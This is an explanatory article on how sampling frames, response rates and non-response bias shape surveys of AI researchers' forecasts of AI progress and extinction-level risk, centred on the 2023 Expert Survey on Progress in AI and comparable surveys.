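# Selection and incentive effects in surveys of AI researchers about risk and impact

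## What the surveys ask and what researchers answer

Surveys of AI researchers collect predictions from people who publish work on artificial intelligence. The questions cover when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, whether AI's long-run effects will be good or bad, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Newspapers and policy analysts quote the answers, which depend on selection and incentive effects as well as on what respondents know about AI. A selection effect arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the wider group they are meant to represent. An incentive effect arises when respondents gain or lose something by giving a particular answer, or have no reason to answer carefully.

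The most cited survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. The 2023 round received answers from 2,778 researchers, more than any earlier survey of the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the fullest account of that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed paper published in October 2025.

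### The 2023 survey as a respondent met it

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The email described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, for completing an online questionnaire. Grace and colleagues kept the description vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. This only partly hid the subject, because the email also linked to earlier rounds of the survey and gave some of the organizers' names and affiliations.

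According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers first tested payment by offering $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone. They then sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on October 24.

The questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were nearly identical to those in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). On the first page of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts warned that many questions "involve substantial uncertainties" and asked for "current best guesses". It put the median time for the 2023 version at 16 minutes, which leaves little time to research any one answer.

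The survey software randomly assigned each respondent a subset of the questions. Each person gave forecasts for only four of 39 specific tasks, for example, and saw one of several wordings on other topics. This lets the organizers cover many more questions in a quarter of an hour and compare wordings, because the groups that saw each wording differ only by chance. It also means that fewer people answer each question, which has misled some readers. For example, only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered one question about extinction because the software gave nearly all the others a different version, not because they refused to answer.

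An early question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60.

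Respondents were later asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The software did not let anyone skip this question. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In what follows, "extinction-level outcome" means anything that fits that phrase.

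### The main results

On the five long-run outcomes, AI Impacts collected 2,704 answers.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The 5% in the bottom row is the best-known number in the series. It is the median answer, and it assumes that HLMI is built.

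Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But Grace and colleagues found that 58% of all respondents, and 48% of these optimists, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Nearly two-thirds gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

A second much-quoted result is that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share was 38% on the five-outcome question and 41%, 47% and 51% on the three direct questions, whose median answers were 5% or 10%.

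The headline date for HLMI is 2047, and it takes some arithmetic to get there. For each respondent the analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three year-and-probability pairs. The curve gives that person's probability, F(t), that HLMI exists by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The curve averaged over 1,714 answers reaches a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The median respondent would not necessarily name 2047, and individual curves vary widely. The date also depends on how the question is asked. Asking about "full automation of labor", a closely related milestone, gave a 50% date of 2116.

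### Why the mean is higher than the median

Suppose five researchers give these probabilities for an extremely bad outcome: 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 30%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 45/5, or 9%. These answers are invented, but their median and mean match the real 2023 figures. In this example, the mean is higher than the median almost entirely because of one person, who contributes 30 of the 45 points.

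If that person says 80% instead, the mean jumps to 19% and the median stays at 5%. If the middle researcher drops from 5% to 3% and everyone else keeps their original answer, the median falls to 3% while the mean barely moves, to 8.6%. Estimates of the probability of a rare disaster are nearly always skewed this way, because an answer can be far above 5% but no more than five points below it.

The gap between the median and the mean is wider on the direct question about extinction-level outcomes. Its most general wording, with no time limit and no stated cause, drew a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a report that researchers see a 5% risk and a report that they see a 16% risk can both describe the same 1,321 answers. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary respondent thinks. The mean better reflects how worried the most concerned minority is, but a few very high answers can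 move it a long way. In the table above, the five means add up to 100%, as each person's answers had to, but the five medians add up to only 75%, so the medians do not form a single coherent forecast.

### How the figures moved between rounds

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
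| Year by which HLMI has even odds | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The date from the 2022 survey was first reported as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that small changes to the code and data cleaning shifted it by a year.

The median in the top row was stable over seven years, but other measures of the same question changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If about two percentage points more of the respondents had given at least 10% in 2022, the median would have jumped to 10%. It stayed at 5% in 2023 because the middle respondent was still among the roughly one in five who gave at least 5% but less than 10%. A median can stay at a popular round number while the answers on either side of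 it change. A quarter of respondents gave exactly 0% in 2022, according to the results page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those in 2022, but on average they put less probability on the worst outcome.

Some of the difference could come from the survey itself. The 2022 round covered two conferences and the 2023 round covered six venues, although respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full 2023 sample. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 73% in 2022.

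The fourth round took place in 2024. In *FAQ*, an October 31, 2025 post on the survey's methods, Grace (2025) described the round's results as "coming soon", but they had not appeared by early December 2026. The newest published ESPAI figures therefore record what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023, more than three years ago.

### Four terms for what can go wrong

The sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey draws its invitations. ESPAI's 2023 frame was researchers who had published at the six venues, so those who published elsewhere, or not at all, could not be invited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the frame can matter. The organizers of a Harvard University event asked its audience a question adapted from ESPAI's on extinction-level outcomes. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band,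 compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The study gives one likely reason for the gap as the audience having chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. It also lists a small change in wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

The response rate is the share of successfully contacted people who answer. AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses in 2023, of which 1,607 failed. That left 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The rate in 2022 was 17%.

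Non-response bias occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not prove it exists. A survey with a 15% response rate can still be accurate if the other 85% hold the same mix of opinions. If their opinions differ, a larger survey with the same pattern of non-response will give a more precise result with the same bias.

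Item non-response means starting a survey but skipping a question or leaving partway. It would distort the risk figures if, say, unconcerned researchers quit when they saw the word "extinction". It was rare in 2023, when on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### A report of opinion or a forecast

Some people take a figure such as 5% as a report of what AI researchers believe, and others take it as a forecast of what AI will do. Evidence that would support one use does little to support the other.

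The figure's accuracy as a report of opinion depends on whether the survey samples the right people, whether those who reply resemble those who do not, whether everyone understands the question in about the same way, and whether they answer sincerely. Whether the respondents are right about AI matters only when the figure is used as a forecast. In that case, the useful evidence is whether the same kind of people have predicted AI progress well before, and whether their answers hold steady when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. A small, unrepresentative panel with a strong record might give a better forecast than a perfectly representative survey of bad forecasters.

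Grace and colleagues, who run ESPAI, caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their answers "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They note that respondents disagree so widely that many must be far off, and that seemingly minor changes to a question produce large changes in the answers. But they add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. This depends on the errors pointing in different directions and canceling, so averaging would not correct a mistake shared by the whole profession.

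AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two reasons for publishing the numbers. One is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproves this. This claim is about researchers' opinions, and the evidence for it is strong. The 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance amount to roughly 1,560 people. Even if every researcher who ignored the email put the chance at zero, those 1,560 would make up more than 8% of everyone AI Impacts reached. Whether the typical researcher shares the concern is harder to establish, because that depends on the views of those who didn't respond.

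The other reason is that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. It is hard to dispute that decisions depend on guesses, but a survey of beliefs cannot establish that the respondents' guesses are more accurate without a comparison between past forecasts and events.

### The figures in the press and in policy work

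The two uses are often confused when the numbers are quoted outside the paper. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the preprint came out in January 2024, the headlines were versions of the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That claim presents the median of a very wide spread of answers as a collective view. It also narrows the outcome to extinction, which the five-outcome question gives only as an example of something extremely bad, while the direct questions also include permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that summarizing the answers as "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind, and cites some written comments that suggest they did.

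Pillay (2024) presented the survey in *TIME* as an account of what AI researchers think, which is the use its design best supports. The article also described researchers as all agreeing that AI safety research should be prioritized, but in the 2023 data 70% wanted society to give it more priority than it had, 22% about the same and 8% less.

Policy analysis tends to cite the date more than the 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods published in April 2026, cites the 2047 estimate as an example of expert evidence and warns about selection and framing effects. By then the estimate was two and a half years old. Newer surveys are also starting to draw attention. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of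 the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The closest question in the 2023 ESPAI was what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace. The two surveys put different questions to different groups, so the gap between the results does not show that researchers changed their minds.

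## Who is invited

No license or register defines an "AI expert", so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts, and that choice affects the result. The 2023 ESPAI surveyed people who had published at one of six venues the year before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also accepted people who had worked in machine learning for a year, whether or not they had published. The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* were foreign policy specialists, though a headline could describe them, like the other two groups, as experts on AI.

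Organizers find respondents mainly by taking names from publications, picking a panel by hand, recruiting through their own networks, or surveying whoever attends an event.

### Lists of published authors

Most large surveys start from a list of people who have published research on AI. The main advantage is that outsiders can check the list by rebuilding it from the conference programs. Organizers who stick to it cannot leave out people whose opinions they dislike.

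Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the fieldwork took place in autumn 2019, and 524 people (20%) responded. AI Impacts drew its 2016 and 2022 samples from the same two conferences, so the three surveys give a rough idea of how much answers vary when the sampling frame stays the same. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Part of the dip may come from the definition of human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is an easier target than ESPAI's "every task". Even so, the median fell by more than half under one frame, so differences in frame may not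 explain every gap between surveys.

In 2023 AI Impacts kept most of its survey questions but also recruited from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so adding venues cannot explain much of the 13-year shift in the forecast date for HLMI since 2022.

This is good evidence that the choice among leading venues matters little. But it covers a narrow range of people, because all six venues are selective and publish technical AI research. Researchers who publish elsewhere could think differently.

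O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a much broader list. They collected 165,226 author names from papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The list includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and government use it, but 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Thirty-two respondents said their job did not involve AI.

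The team did not ask for probabilities. Its best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", to which only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first, with 11%. The research program RAI UK published the team's own account under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with a headline adding that the survey "suggests not". The result doesn't establish that, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still name misinformation as the bigger worry. Another 4% of the answers were about aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, which is close to the same subject. The 3% also doesn't contradict the 5% in ESPAI, because the 3% is the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk and the 5% is a probability.

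In the same survey, "response rate" could mean any of three figures. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 whose answers the team analyzed were 4.3%. The team offered no payment. They note that Bao and colleagues, who surveyed AI scientists through a different publication database, reached a similar rate of 8%.

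A survey can also invite researchers from a single branch of the field. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 was for researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Its organizers estimated that 6,323 people had published enough in the field to qualify, and 327 of them answered. Of these, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* reported in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, but a researcher can agree that a catastrophe is plausible without fearing it or thinking it likely.

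Two other organizations published surveys of experts in 2025. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people in the United States whom it found through AI conference programs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, received answers from 475 of its members. Membership lists are as easy to check as publication lists, but they overrepresent people who feel attached to the profession. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of AAAI respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most things people can.

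### Hand-picked panels

Organizers who want particular kinds of knowledge often choose people one by one. The largest project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organization that studies prediction methods, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track forecasts by experts and the general public. When the institute published its first results, the panel had 339 experts:

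| Group | Experts | Share of panel | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | 119 | 35% | Think tanks and other policy groups, including Brookings, RAND and AI Now |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 22% | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 22% | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 20% | 54 professors |

The institute also surveys roughly 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

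Fewer than half of LEAP's experts are computer scientists or work in the AI industry, so the "median expert" in the institute's reports could easily be an economist or a policy analyst. This mix suits many of LEAP's questions, which are about jobs, electricity and the spread of AI through the economy, and on which technical researchers have no obvious advantage. It also means that LEAP and ESPAI medians summarize the views of different professions. That may matter less than it seems, since the institute found hardly any systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts.

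The weakness of a hand-picked panel is that its balance depends on the organizers' judgment. No official rule sets how many economists an AI panel should have, and outsiders have no list they could use to check whether the organizers passed over a school of thought. This problem is greatest for small panels. METR (2025), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, worked with the same institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked, among other things, how likely it was that AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. With eight experts, replacing one or two can move the median a long way, so a group this size is better for finding out why people disagree than for measuring how many hold each view.

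For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with a larger panel, of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, panelists answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team ran three rounds in late 2025 and asked about 24 kinds of risk. Only nine panelists worked at companies that build the most advanced AI.

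Panelists who read each other's reasons can clear up misunderstandings about a question, which isn't possible in a one-off survey like ESPAI. But their final answers are no longer independent, so the mix of people on the panel affects the average both through their own answers and through the arguments everyone else reads.

### Networks, conferences and fellowships

Organizers can also recruit people they already know or people in the same professional circles. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave the same short questionnaire to four groups, two of which came from conferences they had organized or hosted. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) therefore provides unusually direct evidence of how much the sampling frame affects the answers.

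The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended two conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

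| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean chance of "extremely bad" | Median year for even odds of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 2050 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% | 2040 |

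The groups' median dates are within ten years of one another, but one group's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, which the questionnaire explained as "existential catastrophe", is four times as high as another's. Müller and Bostrom point out the gap between the two theoretical groups and the two technical ones. The technical groups' low estimates come from only 55 people, but they are similar to each other.

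The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on how many answers came from each group. If group k has nₖ members in the calculation and a mean answer of mₖ, the combined mean is

M = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + n₃m₃ + n₄m₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Weighting each group by its number of answers gives a combined mean of 17%, close to the published figure. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers but were only 20% of those invited. Weighting each group by the number invited instead lowers the combined mean to 12%. Neither number is the true average for AI experts, because nobody can say what share each group, such as the philosophers or the members of the Greek association, should have. The separate results for each group are more informative than the combined mean.

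The table also shows that a high response rate does not make a survey representative. Müller and Bostrom put their own names on the invitation and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. They attribute the differences in response rates to people in the first two groups knowing who was asking. The highest response rate, 65%, came from people who had traveled to a conference about AGI. Their answers are a fairly reliable guide to what such people thought, but we can infer little from them about the rest of the field.

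Field combined several of these methods. Most of the 1,090 people on the mailing list had published papers at NeurIPS. Field also included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated. In total, 111 people (10%) answered, and more than three-quarters of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

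The fellows were too few to raise this result much. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents and averaged 4.71 on a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, compared with 3.92 for all respondents. Removing them lowers the overall average only to about 3.84. The recruitment has a larger effect on the comparison between professions, because the result for safety researchers comes from about ten people, most of them from one fellowship.

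### Self-selected audiences

The fourth kind of survey has no invitation list. The organizers question the people who came, and those people came because the subject interested them. The extreme case is the audience at Harvard University whose median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Greg Kestin, who moderated the event in March 2026, and Nate Soares, who spoke at it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and was there to discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the questions both before and after the event. Eight of those were faculty members or academic researchers.

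Besides self-selection, the answer bands and the time between the surveys, Kestin and Soares point to the wording of their question. It told people to assume AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have raised the answers. They add that the researchers' figure may also be biased. Knowing the technical problems could raise a researcher's estimate, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may be less likely to choose a career in it.

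Before the talk, attendees from inside and outside universities gave similar estimates, and those who had read a lot about the subject did not differ significantly from those who had read little. Neither occupation nor familiarity explains why the audience was so worried, which makes it more likely that worried people chose to attend.

The other result comes from a question worded identically in each survey. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a sentence taken verbatim from a 2023 public statement. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed. In a 2023 poll of American voters 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. The surveys were taken at different times, but a gap of about 50 points between two groups connected with the same university is hard to explain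 without self-selection.

Audiences can also lean the other way. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of the 123 respondents, 41% said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In 2011, 35 attendees at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The two polls used different questions, but people also attended the conferences for different reasons.

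### The surveys compared

The table below compares these surveys with the 2023 ESPAI. The years are when the fieldwork took place, except for Pew, the AAAI and Field, where they are years of publication. The Pew and AAAI details come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who give no response rates for either survey. For LEAP and the Delphi study, the table lists only panel sizes.

| Survey | Year | Frame | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Nearest risk result |
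|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference networks, a national association and top-cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% | Mean of 18% for "extremely bad"; 6% to 24% by group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | Authors at two conferences | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Median of 2% for "extremely bad" |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Published language researchers | 6,323 eligible | 327 | 5% | 36% call a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible |
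| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 reached | 2,778 | 15% | Median of 5% and mean of 9% for "extremely bad" |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of papers in an online repository | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% | 3% name existential risk as their main worry |
| Pew | 2025 | US-based experts from conference programs | – | 1,013 | – | Experts, like the public, want more regulation |
| AAAI | 2025 | Members of a professional society | – | 475 | – | 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly |
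| Field | 2025 | Conference authors, students, contacts and fellows | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | Delphi panel | – | 272 | – | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of 24 risks |
| LEAP | 2025 on | Hand-picked panel in four fields | – | 339 | – | About a 25% chance, if AI progress is rapid, that two of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 |

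Only three of these surveys can be compared closely, because Müller and Bostrom, Zhang and colleagues, and AI Impacts all used versions of the five-outcome question. Even then, means can only be compared with means. The 2013 means for the two technical groups, 6% and 8%, are close to the ESPAI mean of 9% ten years later, while the means from the philosophy and AGI conferences are two to three times as high. Apart from the ESPAI mean of 14% in 2022, published technical researchers have given fairly similar answers to this question across different lists and years.

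The other results measure different things. The Metasurvey and Field asked for agreement with a statement, so their results are percentages of people, not probabilities. The Pew and AAAI results in the table are about what should be done. The LEAP result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is conditional on rapid AI progress and concerns the loss of democracy.

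The Delphi result is the easiest to misread because it counts catastrophes far less severe than extinction. Its estimates, at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks within only five years, look far more alarming than ESPAI's 5%. But Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. Someone could consistently give 20% to a catastrophe of this kind and well under 1% to extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

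### People missing from publication lists

Publication lists leave out people who work on AI without publishing, including engineers who build and run large models, managers who decide what to build, and researchers whose employers keep their results private. This gap has probably grown. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI research was "becoming rapidly privatised" at the time of their survey, which would mean that more of the relevant knowledge belongs to people who never appear in conference programs. Lists also go out of date. The 2023 ESPAI invited people who had published in 2022, so it could not include anyone whose first paper came later. O'Donovan and colleagues also surveyed only in English and reached only people who had published in English.

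People left out of these surveys may expect faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the most advanced AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, while the published authors surveyed in ESPAI gave 2047 for HLMI. This is weak evidence about ordinary staff, because company leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress and AGI is usually a lower bar than HLMI. LEAP includes 20 people from five leading companies and the Delphi panel includes nine from frontier companies, too few to establish what such employees think as a group.

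In 2023, 2,704 people answered ESPAI's five-outcome question, and 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median, ESPAI's best-known number, was 5%. To raise it to 10%, AI Impacts would have had to add about 650 people from the missing group who all gave 10% or more, almost a fifth of the enlarged sample. The mean is much easier to move. If those 650 people gave an average of 50%, the mean would rise from 9% to about 17%. Adding 650 people who gave 0% would lower it only to about 7%.

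## Who answers, and how non-response could shift the estimates

Of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023, 15,681 (85%) answered no questions. Their views are unknown, but arithmetic shows how much they would have to differ from respondents' views to change the headline results, and AI Impacts has some evidence on whether they differed that much.

### The formula for non-response bias

Let r be the response rate, R the average answer of the people who responded, and N the average answer that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone contacted is then rR + (1 − r)N. Subtracting this from R gives the bias in the respondents' average:

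bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Non-response bias in a mean is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the means for respondents and non-respondents. In 2023, 85% did not respond, and those who did gave an extremely bad outcome a mean chance of 9%. If non-respondents would have averaged 5%, the bias is 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points, and the mean for everyone is 5.6%. With a response rate of 60% and the same four-point difference, the bias would be 1.6 points.

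A low response rate therefore biases the estimates only if respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions, and it magnifies the effect of any difference. Organizers know their response rate exactly but can only guess at the difference, which is probably why arguments about ESPAI so often come back to the 15% figure.

Across surveys in general, the response rate is a poor guide to non-response bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, compiled 59 studies designed to measure that bias. The US National Academies report that this compilation found very little correlation between non-response and bias. They add that if the two rose and fell together, organizers could fix the problem by trying harder to get replies.

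Extra effort to raise the response rate can fail to reduce non-response bias because it may bring in more of the same kind of people. An invitation that mentioned human extinction might have drawn more replies from worried researchers, raising both the response rate and the difference between respondents and non-respondents. This difference also varies by question, so a survey can accurately estimate researchers' views on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive but be badly off about their views on risk.

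A survey with a typical response rate can still have a large bias, so ESPAI's normal response rate of 15% does little to show that its estimates are unbiased. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis by Hamilton of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.

### What the 2023 figures allow

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Because only 15% of those contacted responded, this group makes up 5.7% of everyone contacted (0.15 × 38%). Without any assumption about non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 5.7%, if none of them shared this view, to 90.7% (5.7% + 85%), if all of them did. With the same 38% but a response rate of 60%, the range would have been 23% to 63%.

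Neither extreme is believable. A more useful approach is to suppose that people who hold a view were k times as likely to answer as people who do not. Let p be the share of everyone contacted who hold the view, and s their share among respondents. Then

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s = 0.38 and k = 3, p is 0.38 / (0.38 + 1.86), or 17%. The table gives the true share for other values of k. In the second column, k compares people who gave at least 10% with everyone else. The third column uses a cutoff of 5% instead.

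| k | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.67 | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.37 | 31% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

The well-known median of 5% depends on the third column, because the median is at least 5% only if half or more of researchers give 5% or higher. Among respondents 57.8% did, but a k of about 1.37 is enough to bring the share among all researchers down to half. At an overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that 17% of the more worried researchers answered and 13% of the less worried ones, a difference of less than five points that would be hard to notice.

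The claim that a substantial minority sees a serious risk is much more robust to non-response. People who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more would still make up 17% of researchers even if about 34% of them had answered the survey, compared with 11% of everyone else.

### The dispute over how strong the selection was

When AI Impacts posted a summary of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many members who worry about AI risk, a commenter called lilly objected to the 15% response rate. lilly argued that researchers who are not concerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. The commenter thought the subject made bias especially likely, and that the response rate looked worse because few other large surveys pay respondents nearly as well. lilly also cited medical journals that ask for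 response rates above 60% or 65%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias was supposed to be. He put the share of respondents who gave at least 10% at roughly 40%. For the true share to be 20%, people worried about risk would have to be about three times as likely to answer, which seemed implausible to him for a survey whose invitation was about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in response rates, such as that between academic and industry researchers, were around 1.5 to 1. He expected any selection by opinion to be about as large, so the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%".

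These numbers match the formula for p. With s = 0.4, a k of 1.5 gives 31%, and a k of 1/1.5, meaning that worried people were less likely to answer, gives 50%. This is a convincing defense of the claim that many researchers see a serious risk, but a weaker defense of the median. A k of 1.5, which Christiano considers plausible, lowers the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 48%, and so would put the median below 5%.

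The journals' rule is less relevant than it looks, because the work of Groves and Peytcheva suggests that a survey's response rate is a poor guide to how wrong the survey is. Editors still have good reason to want a high response rate, since it limits how wrong a survey can be.

Christiano also argued that non-response is less of a problem for comparisons between questions or years, because the same kinds of people are missing each time. That seems right for two questions in the same survey. It is less certain for 2022 and 2023, because ChatGPT made the subject famous in between and may have changed who chose to answer.

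Katja Grace asked where lilly got the impression that most AI researchers are unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than the survey. lilly mainly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues. Grace has the better argument here, because two professors' acquaintances are a smaller and more selective sample than 2,778 people from a published list, and because Christiano's impression of academic opinion was broadly in line with the survey.

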